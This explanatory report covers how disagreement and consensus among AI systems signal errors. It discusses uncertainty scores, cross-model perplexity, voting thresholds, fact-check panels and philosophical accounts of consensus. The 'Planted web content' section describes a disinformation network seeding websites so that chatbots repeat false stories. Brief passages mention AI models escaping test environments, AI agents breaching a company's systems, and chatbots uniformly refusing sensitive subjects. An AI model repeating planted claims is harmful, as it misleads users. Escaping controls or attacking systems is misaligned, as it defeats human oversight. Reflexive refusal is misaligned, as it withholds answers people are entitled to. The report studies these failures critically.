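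Now suppose that A answers 1648 half the time and 1650 the other half. Its within-model uncertainty is 0.5. Its average dissimilarity from the other models rises to 0.83, because it now matches B only half the time. But its between-model uncertainty falls to 0.33, because this measure subtracts within-model uncertainty from the average dissimilarity. Between-model uncertainty alone can therefore be low for a very doubtful answer. Hamidieh and colleagues add the within-model and between-model uncertainties, which restores the average dissimilarity from the other models. This is 0.67 when A always gives the same answer and 0.83 when its answer varies.

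They tested the scores on five small downloadable models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Granite-3.0-8B), using 100 questions from each of ten tasks. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers from one model for the within-model score and two answers from each of the five models for the others. On average, the sum beat within-model uncertainty on all ten tasks. These are the average AUROCs for seven of them:

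| Task | Within-model | Between-model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-English translation (WMT16) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
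| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The largest gains were on HotpotQA, CoQA and translation. The HotpotQA result is the most reliable of the three because each model made between 29 and 42 errors. On the other two tasks, every model was right more than 90% of the time, so each AUROC depends on how the score ranked just three to nine wrong answers. The method helped least on TruthfulQA, school mathematics and questions about scientific papers.

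On a trivia test, one answer from each of the five models flagged wrong answers better than twenty answers from one model, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 compared with 0.71 to 0.84. The sum also did better for two larger models on short factual questions, raising the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 is still close to useless, since random guessing gives 0.5. Newer models had long replaced both by December 2026.

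*CoE* proposes a related score for a whole panel of models. The score combines each model's semantic entropy with how far the models diverge from the panel's average.

### Letting a second model read the answer

Sampling answers from five models is expensive. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposed a cheaper method in March 2026, in which a second model processes the first one's answer but writes nothing itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program can therefore feed it the question and the answer, and record the probability *p* that it gave to each of the answer's *T* tokens. The score, called cross-model perplexity, is

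$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

The perplexity is 2 if the reading model gave every token a probability of 50%, and 100 if it gave every token 1%, in which case the answer counts as suspect. In one illustration, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gave the year a low probability.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the reading model's accuracy was over five percentage points higher than the answering model's. The answering model's own uncertainty is the entropy of its token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible tokens.

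| Test | Answering model's own uncertainty | Cross-model perplexity | Whether the two models' answers differ | Semantic entropy, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Trivia with a passage to read | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Trivia without a passage | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Cross-model perplexity flagged wrong answers clearly better than the answering model's own uncertainty on multiple-choice questions and slightly better on mathematics, but worse on both trivia tests. Asking the second model the same question and comparing the answers did better on all four. The two methods were nearly tied on multiple choice because the answer is a single letter, so perplexity measures little more than whether the second model would have chosen the same one. They were far apart on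 mathematics. A likely reason is that the second model processes the faulty working first, so the wrong result no longer has high perplexity. Scoring only the final number instead of the whole solution did not help.

The 0.90 for comparing mathematics answers is less impressive given that Qwen2.5-7B, the second model in several of these pairs, solved 90% of the problems. When another model gave a different answer, that answer was usually wrong. A user with access to Qwen2.5-7B could have used its answers without comparing them. Cross-model perplexity makes more sense for a company that wants to monitor a cheap model without paying a better one to answer every question.

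A reading model does not always have to be much better than the answering model to flag its errors. On multiple-choice questions, OLMo-3-7B's own uncertainty detected its errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), but the perplexity that Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, assigned to the same answers had an AUROC of 0.90. Across all the pairs on this test, the gap in accuracy between the two models made no clear difference to how well errors were detected. On trivia, a more accurate reading model helped.

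The method failed outright for one pair of models tested on trivia. When Qwen2.5-7B read answers from the almost equally accurate Mistral-7B, its perplexity scored 0.42, while a measure of Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the two models shared the same weaknesses, but their other figures suggest that the problem was perplexity itself. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored even lower (0.30), and a different measure of Qwen's uncertainty about the same answers reached 0.77. Perplexity penalizes unexpected wording as well as unexpected facts, which may explain the low scores.

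### Looking at what the models disagree about

A vote count treats all 3-2 splits alike. In *DiscoUQ*, Jiang (2026) tried to distinguish them by examining the reasons behind the votes. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, each told to play a different role, such as devil's advocate, answered 2,750 questions. Whenever they split, the same model rated how much the two sides relied on the same evidence, whether the minority raised anything new, how strong the minority's argument was, how confident the majority sounded, how complex the reasoning was, and at what stage the two sides diverged. Jiang then trained a simple statistical model on questions with known answers to predict from these ratings whether the majority was right.

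The average AUROC rose from 0.77 for vote counting to 0.80. The gain was largest on TruthfulQA (0.80 to 0.87), but the method did worse than vote counting on easy science questions. Jiang concludes that a majority is less reliable when the minority offers new evidence and a strong argument, and is typically right when both sides share the evidence and diverge only at the end. The support for this is thin. Among closely divided votes on one test, majorities were right 60% of the time when the sides shared evidence and diverged late, and 25% of the time when they shared little evidence, but the 25% figure comes from only eight questions.

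The new scores were also better calibrated. Their confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for raw vote shares. Some of this improvement probably comes from the training rather than the ratings, since Jiang could have used the same known answers to rescale the vote shares. When a vote is unanimous, there is no disagreement to examine, and on unanimous answers to one set of yes-or-no questions, the method's AUROC was only 0.59.

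Other researchers train a program to choose among the models' answers. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) reports that such a program, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. These numbers deserve little weight because Kallem describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. In one case study, Kallem also describes "most models" repeating a myth while two others avoid it, which is impossible with three models.

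Althoubi is much less optimistic about choosing answers this way. None of the seven methods of weighting votes by confidence, tested on eight models and five benchmarks, reliably beat a plain majority vote. A trained combination of six signals gave no improvement outside the mathematics problems it was trained on. One signal, a high probability for the answer, suggested that Qwen3-8B was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on. Jiang's ratings did carry over from one benchmark to another, but they were used only to rank the majority's answers by reliability, which is easier than finding better answers.

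### Answering only when enough votes agree

A panel of AI systems can act on disagreement by withholding an answer. In *Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination* (2024), seven AI agents checked heart reports for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The panel accepted a label if it got at least four votes. Otherwise, a person reviewed the report.

Requiring more agreement makes the remaining answers more reliable but leaves more questions unanswered. If Kohli's nine judges had answered only when unanimous, they would have covered 32% of the sentence pairs and been wrong on 9% of those. Accepting one dissenter would have raised coverage to 50% and the error rate to 13%. With no agreement requirement, the panel was wrong on 28% of all pairs.

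Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, tested copies of Llama 3 that gave an answer only when enough of them agreed. Stricter agreement thresholds raised the share of given answers that were correct from 70% to 93% when the copies extracted the severity of a leaking heart valve from 500 surgical patients' reports, and from 61% to 88% on multiplication problems. But a stricter threshold only withholds answers, including some correct ones, so a hospital benefits only if someone can handle the remaining cases.

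Their analysis also shows that errors get through on questions where the model tends to give the same wrong answer. If each copy gives that answer 90% of the time, seven copies will produce at least six votes for it in 85% of cases. On questions where the model guesses, the votes scatter and no answer reaches the threshold.

Better uncertainty signals make withholding answers more effective, though sometimes only slightly. The five models that Hamidieh and colleagues tested answered about 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Withholding the fifth of answers with the highest within-model uncertainty raised accuracy on the rest to 66%. Combining that measure with disagreement between models raised it to 69%, and a perfect signal would have raised it to 79%.

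Jiang reports the share of questions each method could answer while staying at least 95% accurate. On MMLU, the share was 40% for vote counting and 66% for the ratings of the disagreement. A simpler method, in which the model read all five responses and then gave its own answer and a confidence score, reached 91%. The model could overrule the majority, so part of this method's advantage came from correcting answers rather than spotting doubtful ones. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, no method could answer more than 2% of the questions at that accuracy.

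### When the signal fails

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on open questions, and a second model answers them too. Their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The quality of the warning then depends on the second model:

| Second model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC | Flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 100% | 10% | 0.95 | 53% |
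| Right 50% of the time | 100% | 50% | 0.75 | 18% |
| As in the first row, but repeats half of the first model's errors | 50% | 10% | 0.70 | 36% |

A weak second model causes false alarms, because most of its disagreements are its own mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues found this in school mathematics, where adding four other models to Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the five, lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. But weaker models can still be useful. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved detection of the errors that the much larger Qwen2.5-32B made on trivia. When Jiang replaced two of the five Qwen copies with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of the vote count on TruthfulQA rose from 0.80 to 0.88. Gorbett and Jana did not test a reading model less accurate than the answering one.

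Shared errors are harder to deal with because they produce no warning. On graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models got wrong in the same way, Ding found that average self-consistency was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude, so within-model and between-model uncertainty would both have been low. Choosing comparison models that are too alike has the same effect. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced other companies' models with slightly altered copies of the model being checked, the improvement was smaller and less regular.

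Open-ended tasks cause false alarms even with good models, because two different answers can both be right. Hamidieh and colleagues found that between-model uncertainty worked best on tasks where the models tended to succeed on the same questions, and worst where each succeeded on different ones. They attribute the small gain on TruthfulQA to its many acceptable answers. This explanation only partly fits the results for news summaries. Between-model uncertainty alone was almost useless there, but adding it to within-model uncertainty raised the average AUROC from 0.60 to 0.71. Most of that improvement came from models that rarely wrote an acceptable summary, and the score fell slightly for the two best models.

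## What does a false consensus look like, and how can it be told from a defensible one?

A false consensus produces the same votes as a correct one. To tell them apart, a user has to find out why the systems agree by checking where their answers came from and whether the systems still agree when the question changes. Checks that take little effort cannot prove that an agreed answer is right, but they can show that the agreement is weak evidence for it.

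### How systems come to agree on a wrong answer

Some false beliefs are very common in language models' training text, so several models can repeat the same one. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge statements from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On average, the two models in a pair both accepted 21% of the false statements, even after an adjustment for models that accept statements too readily.

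Systems can also agree because their knowledge is out of date. The two models that denied Zelenskiy's Nobel nomination in Lenz's May 2026 test were probably trained on text older than the nomination. A panel of only those two would have agreed on the wrong answer.

On multiple-choice questions, one wrong option may be plausible enough that every model picks it. For example, on two of the Colombian law questions that every model missed, the models chose a concrete option instead of the correct "both" or "none". The car wash question lists no options, but it also has a plausible wrong answer, since walking is the obvious advice for such a short distance.

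Uniform caution is a less obvious kind of false consensus. If five systems all tell the nurse to consult a pharmacist, they agree on how to respond but not on whether the drugs interact. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive. Lin and Blachez link this to censorship, so their audit illustrates uniform caution but doesn't show that ordinary safety training causes it.

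In August 2024, leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of test questions about the news, and a year later they declined none, according to an audit quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

Finally, systems may cite different pages that all go back to one source. In 2024, a group of scientists posted research online about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* recounts that they also invented the authors and named the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad as funders. ChatGPT and Gemini still treated the condition as real. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the fake work in a medical journal, which retracted their paper after the hoax came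 to light. Before the retraction, a user who got the original posting from one system and the journal paper from another would have seemed to have two sources.

### Planted web content

The scientists behind bixonimania wanted to test chatbots, but propagandists publish false stories hoping that chatbots will spread them. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network. According to NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, the network aims to influence chatbots' answers more than to persuade readers directly.

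The Decoder reported that in a 2025 NewsGuard audit, six of ten chatbots (Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta's chatbot and Perplexity) repeated one of the network's fabricated stories as fact. The network has about 150 websites, so a search can return many pages repeating the same false story. The network's content is also hard to remove from a chatbot's sources. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the websites directly in March 2025, but then cited the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK.

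Six out of ten chatbots repeating the story would not by itself prove a common cause. If ten chatbots each independently repeated 35% of false claims, six or more would repeat any given false claim about one time in ten. The story's single known origin is stronger evidence of a common cause. Someone comparing chatbots' answers needs to know whether they fail on the same claims or on different ones, and the average rates in such audits do not show this.

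NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Lin and Blachez's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (July 2026) found that 11 systems repeated ten pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources available in each language. A panel's agreement can therefore depend on the language of the question.

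NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found better results. In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. There were two questions for each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the false premise.

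NPR counted partly correct answers as failures. For example, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and that the questions did not reflect normal use. The second objection applies to all of these audits, because their designers chose claims they already knew to be false and in circulation.

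Chatbots do not always repeat planted content. In NPR's test, they left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools do worse when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Agreement is therefore more suspect on an obscure or very recent subject, where most of the available pages may come from one source.

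### Asking about a claim and its opposite

In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues proposed a consistency test that can prove some shared errors without an answer key. A user asks each system separately about a claim and its opposite, worded so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A system that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them. If two systems each accept both, they share an error, because each has accepted whichever statement is false.

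Suppose two systems judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true statement, and the contradiction proves that they share an error. In the other four, both reject the true statement, so there is no contradiction to reveal the error. The test can therefore prove a shared error on only 6% of the pairs, although the actual rate is 10%.

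The four remaining errors go undetected because they are consistent. Suppose both systems accept only the true statement in the other 90 pairs. A user without an answer key sees six contradictions and 94 pairs on which the systems agree without contradicting themselves, and cannot tell the four wrong pairs from the 90 right ones. As far as the user can tell, the rate of shared error could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no calculation from the same verdicts can narrow this range without an assumption about which statements are true.

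A shared false belief usually produces consistent errors. If all five of the nurse's systems have read a page that wrongly calls the two drugs safe together, they will reject the claim that the drugs interact dangerously and accept the claim that they do not, so the test will not detect the error.

The test is best at catching a tendency to say yes to everything. Gorbett and colleagues tried it on up to 15 downloadable models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using four sets of paired claims. It proved 71% to 98% of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the set, but only 30% to 78% after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false after that correction, and the test could prove only 2% to 11% of the accepted claims false. A model trained to answer opposites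 consistently would produce almost no contradictions, however many errors it shared with others.

Choosing models from different families hardly reduced false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both probes classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

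The benefit was so small because about half of the false agreement came from the product of the two error rates, a term in the formula for joint errors that does not depend on how the errors correlate. The rate of false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking whether the models belong to different families. These figures come from the internal activity of downloadable models and might differ for the written answers of commercial systems.

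### What makes a consensus defensible

People who rely on human experts face the same problem, and philosophers of science have studied it in detail. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that outsiders who cannot check a claim themselves may infer from experts' agreement that it is true when knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement, better than luck, a shared bias or a wish to present a united front.

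A public consensus can hide real disagreement. Miller gives the example of a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. Leading geneticists disagreed about safe doses but concealed this, partly because they feared physicists would claim the subject for themselves, and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. AI systems could show a similar consensus if their developers trained them to give the same approved answer on a sensitive subject.

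Miller sets three conditions for inferring knowledge from agreement among experts. The experts must share basic concepts and standards of evidence, varied lines of evidence must appear to support the claim, and the experts must be socially diverse. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The requirement of shared concepts excludes agreements that depend on vague words. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, countries agreed on a document that left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. The nurse's systems could similarly agree that two drugs interact "dangerously" when the word refers to a risk of death in one answer and severe nausea in another. She can easily apply this condition to AI systems by defining the word in her question. But all five systems share whatever she adds to the prompt, so a bad definition could make all their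 answers wrong.

Varied evidence matters because each method has its own weaknesses. Miller compares using varied evidence to looking at one sample through several types of microscope. A pattern that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from a flaw in one instrument. He also requires that the experts have not ignored or suppressed evidence that seems to contradict their view.

A user comparing answers from AI systems should count the lines of evidence behind the answers, not the number of systems that agree. Five systems that all found the same case report provide one line of evidence, while one system that found a clinical trial, a laboratory study of how the body breaks down the drugs, and a series of patient reports provides three. A single well-sourced answer can therefore be more defensible than a unanimous panel.

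Miller uses a thought experiment to show why varied evidence is not enough. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer, and several types of study support them. If it then turns out that tobacco companies funded all the studies, knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. A consensus would be more convincing if it included researchers with different employers and financial ties. Diversity also guards against influences that nobody has thought of, which Miller compares to random assignment in clinical trials.

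This condition is the hardest for AI systems to meet. Systems from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they are less diverse than they look, and the family comparison suggests that using a different developer's system offers little protection against a false consensus. A user can get more diversity by checking who wrote and funded the sources, or by asking for evidence published in other languages.

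Even a diverse group can be wrong for a long time. From the mid-1950s, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller gives several separate reasons why the error lasted. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term treatment with antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics. Different biases had all favored the same mistake, so AI systems with different weaknesses may not cancel out one another's errors either.

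### The debate over climate models

A group of climate models resembles a panel of AI systems more closely than a group of human experts does. *When Climate Models Agree* (Parker, 2011) concludes that when all the models agree on an interesting prediction about the future climate, the agreement does not by itself show that the prediction is likely to be true, or that scientists should be significantly more confident in it. The models omit some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way, so they may share errors. This objection applies to what agreement between models adds, not to other evidence about climate change.

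Dethier (2024), in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement can be strong evidence even if models have a lot in common. If *H* is the claim, *e*ᵢ is the answer of model *i* and *E* is all the answers together, his argument comes down to

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{1}{D}\prod_i \frac{P(e_i \mid H)}{P(e_i \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The product measures how strongly the answers would support the claim if the models erred independently. *D* is a penalty for shared error. It measures how much better a false claim would explain the models' tendency to match than a true one would. Agreement supports the claim as long as *D* is smaller than the product.

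Dethier gives an example with ten poor models, each only 1.5 times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 58. Dividing by a penalty of 5 still leaves a factor of about 12, which raises an even chance to 92%.

For AI systems, a penalty of 5 is probably far too low. In the earlier example of five systems that repeat one source on 30% of questions, the penalty is about 130, which reduces the odds from 1,024:1 to about 8:1. For Kohli's nine judges, shared errors reduced the odds that a unanimous verdict was right from roughly 5,000:1 to 10:1, a factor of about 500. Dethier's main point still holds, since odds of 10:1 are considerable evidence, but anyone who treats the votes as independent will be badly overconfident.

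Dethier also assumes that each model does better than a coin toss. He considers this reasonable for climate models because scientists test them thoroughly and would probably have noticed one that did worse. The assumption is less safe for AI systems, which answer questions on every subject. On the very hard yes-or-no questions that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used, the models were usually wrong, so their agreement on an answer was evidence against it. In everyday use, people aren't warned when a question is of this kind.

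Another difference is that climate models' results tend to scatter when the models are wrong, according to research that Dethier cites, so a wide spread is a sign of error. AI systems' wrong answers scatter mainly on questions with many possible answers.

Dethier does accept a version of Parker's conclusion. Suppose every model predicts that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The models then also agree that the warming would be between 1 and 5°C, and their agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the narrower range. Scientists have to look at how the predictions are distributed to choose between the two ranges. Agreement among AI systems has the same limit. If all five systems agree that two drugs interact, the nurse learns little from that agreement about how severe the interaction is, even if each system also estimated the severity.

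### Checking an agreed answer

A user can test an agreed answer with five checks, which become more expensive as they go on.

The easiest check is to ask the reverse question in a new conversation. The nurse could ask whether it is true that the two drugs do *not* interact dangerously. A system that answers yes to both versions has contradicted itself, and its answer should not count toward the consensus. The check works only if the two statements are exact opposites. "The drugs interact dangerously" and "the drugs are safe for everyone" could both be false, for instance if the drugs cause a mild reaction in some patients. The check can expose systems that go along with whatever the question suggests, but it cannot rule out a consistent error that all the systems share.

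The next check is to remove the answer options and ask what happens when a patient takes both drugs. Systems that had guessed, or had picked the same tempting option, are then more likely to give different answers. If they all name the same effect, their agreement is stronger evidence than their five votes for "true". But systems that have learned the same misconception will also agree. Someone also has to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

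Tracing the citations takes longer, because the nurse has to open the pages and follow their references back to where the claim first appeared. She should count these origins, not the links. Tracing would have exposed the false *Le Point* story, which the magazine never published, and the invented funders of the bixonimania research. It also reveals citations that don't support the answer. In a study that NPR describes, the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Tracing can rule out some planted stories and some sources that only appear independent, but it can't show that an honest original source was right or that a system took its answer from the page it cites.

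The nurse can then ask each system for the strongest case against its answer, with evidence. This tests Miller's requirement that nobody has ignored contrary findings. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that just asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. He was speaking from experience, not reporting a measured result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also usually corrected its car wash answer after Jo's follow-up question, but that question pointed to the mistake, and a user who doesn't know the answer may not think to ask one like it. A language model can also write a persuasive case against something true, so the nurse needs to check the evidence it offers. If the systems find no good objection, they may all have missed the same one.

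Checking an answer against a primary source, such as a drug's official product information, a court ruling or the original data, usually takes more work than any other check. In *Five AI Tools, One Atlas*, Miner (2026) describes having five AI tools separately compile records of school data breaches and AI security incidents. He treats agreement between them as a lead to follow up. When he had one tool's collection checked against primary sources, most of it was accurate, but four details were wrong. One entry listed more than 17,000 "actions" by an attacker where the original report had counted recorded events. Another credited a 96% reduction in escapes to monitoring, although the reduction came from telling the model the rules of its test environment. The wrong details looked just like the correct ones. The check covered only that collection, so it doesn't show how often the five tools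 agree on such errors.

Primary sources can settle what a company reported or what a label warns against, but they do not always settle what happened. Miner found that OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had published different accounts of how attacking AI agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and decided to record both. A primary source can also be wrong. In the 1960s, anyone who checked the medical consensus on ulcers against the original research would have found the 1954 paper that seemed to rule out bacteria.

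The order of the checks can change with the question. If the official product information is easy to open, the nurse should read it first and skip the easier checks. Those checks are more useful when she has no primary source at hand, or when the systems agree on many answers and she has to decide which ones to verify.

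## When do AI systems disagree about something that is not in doubt?

AI systems can disagree about a settled fact because they understand the question or use the answer labels differently, find different sources, or answer partly by chance. Such disagreement can make a settled question look open.

### How far apart are the verdicts?

In August 2026, Lenz published the full results of its July test, in which five systems rated 997 claims as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. They were not unanimous on 63% of the claims, but most of these splits were narrow:

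| Largest gap between two verdicts | Claims | Share of all claims | Share of splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unanimous) | 365 | 37% | |
| One step | 400 | 40% | 63% |
| Two steps | 123 | 12% | 19% |
| Three steps | 75 | 8% | 12% |
| Four steps (True against False) | 34 | 3% | 5% |

A one-step difference can still matter. If one system tells the nurse that two drugs are safe together and another adds "except for patients with kidney disease", the caveat may be the most important part of the answer. But the systems may also have the same information and differ only over whether a caveat calls for a lower label. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 60% of the claims True and 7% Mostly True, while Sonar Deep Research rated 32% True and 28% Mostly True. The combined shares are much closer, at 67% and 60%. All five systems rated between 23% and 28% of the claims False or Mostly False. These totals don't prove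 that the systems sorted the same claims the same way, but they suggest that much of the disagreement was over whether a claim was True or Mostly True.

The five systems rarely all agreed on a middle label. When at least three chose True, all five did 54% of the time, and for False the figure was 51%. For Mostly True, Mixed and Mostly False, it was only 5%, 7% and 11%. Lenz suggests that clear-cut claims may be easier to judge, or that the systems draw the boundaries between labels differently. The middle labels also have a neighbor on each side, so a system can differ from the others by one step in either direction.

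Even the widest splits depend partly on how systems use the scale. Lenz lists 20 claims that at least one system called True and another False. Gemini answered True or False to all 20, and Grok 4.5 to 18. On 16 of them, one of these two systems answered True and the other False, although across the whole study they gave identical verdicts more often than any other pair (76% of the time). Two systems that seldom use the middle labels will usually match exactly, but when they differ, they tend to give opposite answers. A split between True and False therefore doesn't always reflect more doubt than one between Mostly True and Mostly False.

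A high confidence score from one system is a poor sign that the others agree, because the systems were highly confident about most claims. The lowest of the five scores is more informative. Of the 451 claims where every system gave a 9 or 10, only 3% had verdicts two or more steps apart, compared with about 40% of the other 546. But a user has to ask all five systems to find the lowest score, and some scores are hard to interpret. For example, Gemini may sometimes have used 1 to mean 100%. It never gave a score from 2 to 7, but it gave 24 verdicts a 1, which the prompt defined as "completely uncertain". All 24 were True or False, and at most three of those claims had verdicts two or more steps apart.

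### The first version and its critics

The first version of the study, from May 2026, found much sharper disagreement. Lenz reported that the panel was not unanimous on 67% of 1,000 claims. On 34% of the claims, the verdicts were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale, and on 21%, at least one system answered True and another False.

The archive record from Lenz lists five members of this panel: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro with search, and Sonar Pro. The August paper refers to four models, presumably because it counts Gemini once. The two versions of Gemini gave the same verdict on 75% of the claims, more often than any other pair, so the panel was less varied than five separate models would have been.

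*Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* (kostaj, 2026) had AI systems label claims True, Mostly True, Misleading or False, without defining the labels, and told them not to explain or qualify their answers. The software developer Simon Willison criticized this in a discussion of the paper on the forum Hacker News. His first example was the claim that all almonds are grown in California, which Claude Opus 4.7 called Misleading and the other systems called False. He later regretted choosing it and offered better examples, including the claim that incomplete forms are "among the most common reasons" why Egyptian visa applications fail. The systems were split between True and Mostly True, which mean much the same for a claim worded so loosely.

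Other commenters pointed out that a statement can be both true and misleading. This weakens Lenz's argument that only one label can be correct for each claim, and that at least one system must therefore be wrong whenever systems give different labels.

Willison also objected that the systems could not answer "don't know". One claim was that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on May 18, 2026, days before Lenz published its results. Three of the five systems could not search the web, so they could only guess. Lenz had considered letting the systems abstain, but some abstained on the harder claims while others always gave a verdict, which would have made them difficult to compare.

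For the August version, Lenz defined every label, replaced Misleading with Mixed and Mostly False, and gave all the systems web search. It also asked them for a few sentences of reasoning before each verdict and a confidence score after it, but still did not let them abstain.

The share of claims that one model rated True and another rated False fell from 21% to 3%. The longer scale explains some of this, because True and False are now four steps apart instead of three. But only 11% of the claims in August had verdicts three or more steps apart. Lenz warns against comparing the two versions' numbers. It also switched to newer models and collected new claims, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from clearer labels.

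The new definitions still overlap. A claim with one small error fits both Mostly True ("largely accurate with minor caveats") and Mixed ("both accurate and inaccurate elements"). People have trouble with such labels too. Lenz cites another collection of real-world claims on which human annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Neither version of the study has an answer key, so we can't tell how many of the disagreements concerned settled facts.

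### Disagreement on questions with known answers

AI systems also often disagree on test questions that have an answer key. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro and 448 from GPQA. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs disagreed on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. Even the models with the most similar scores disagreed substantially.

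Two different answers to such a question cannot both be right, so if two models disagree on 38% of the questions, their average error rate must be at least 19%. These results are compatible with the evidence that models share many errors. Two models that were each right 70% of the time and erred independently would disagree on at least 42% of questions, more than any of these pairs did.

Yang and Wang used settings that remove most of the chance variation in a model's answers, and concluded that the models differ systematically in what they get right. Some of the differences could still come from superficial features, such as the order of the options.

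These differences can change the results of research that uses AI to label data. Yang and Wang had eight models rescore student essays from an American trial of a literacy program. The program appeared to improve the students' writing whichever model's scores were used, but the estimated effect size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using human graders' scores.

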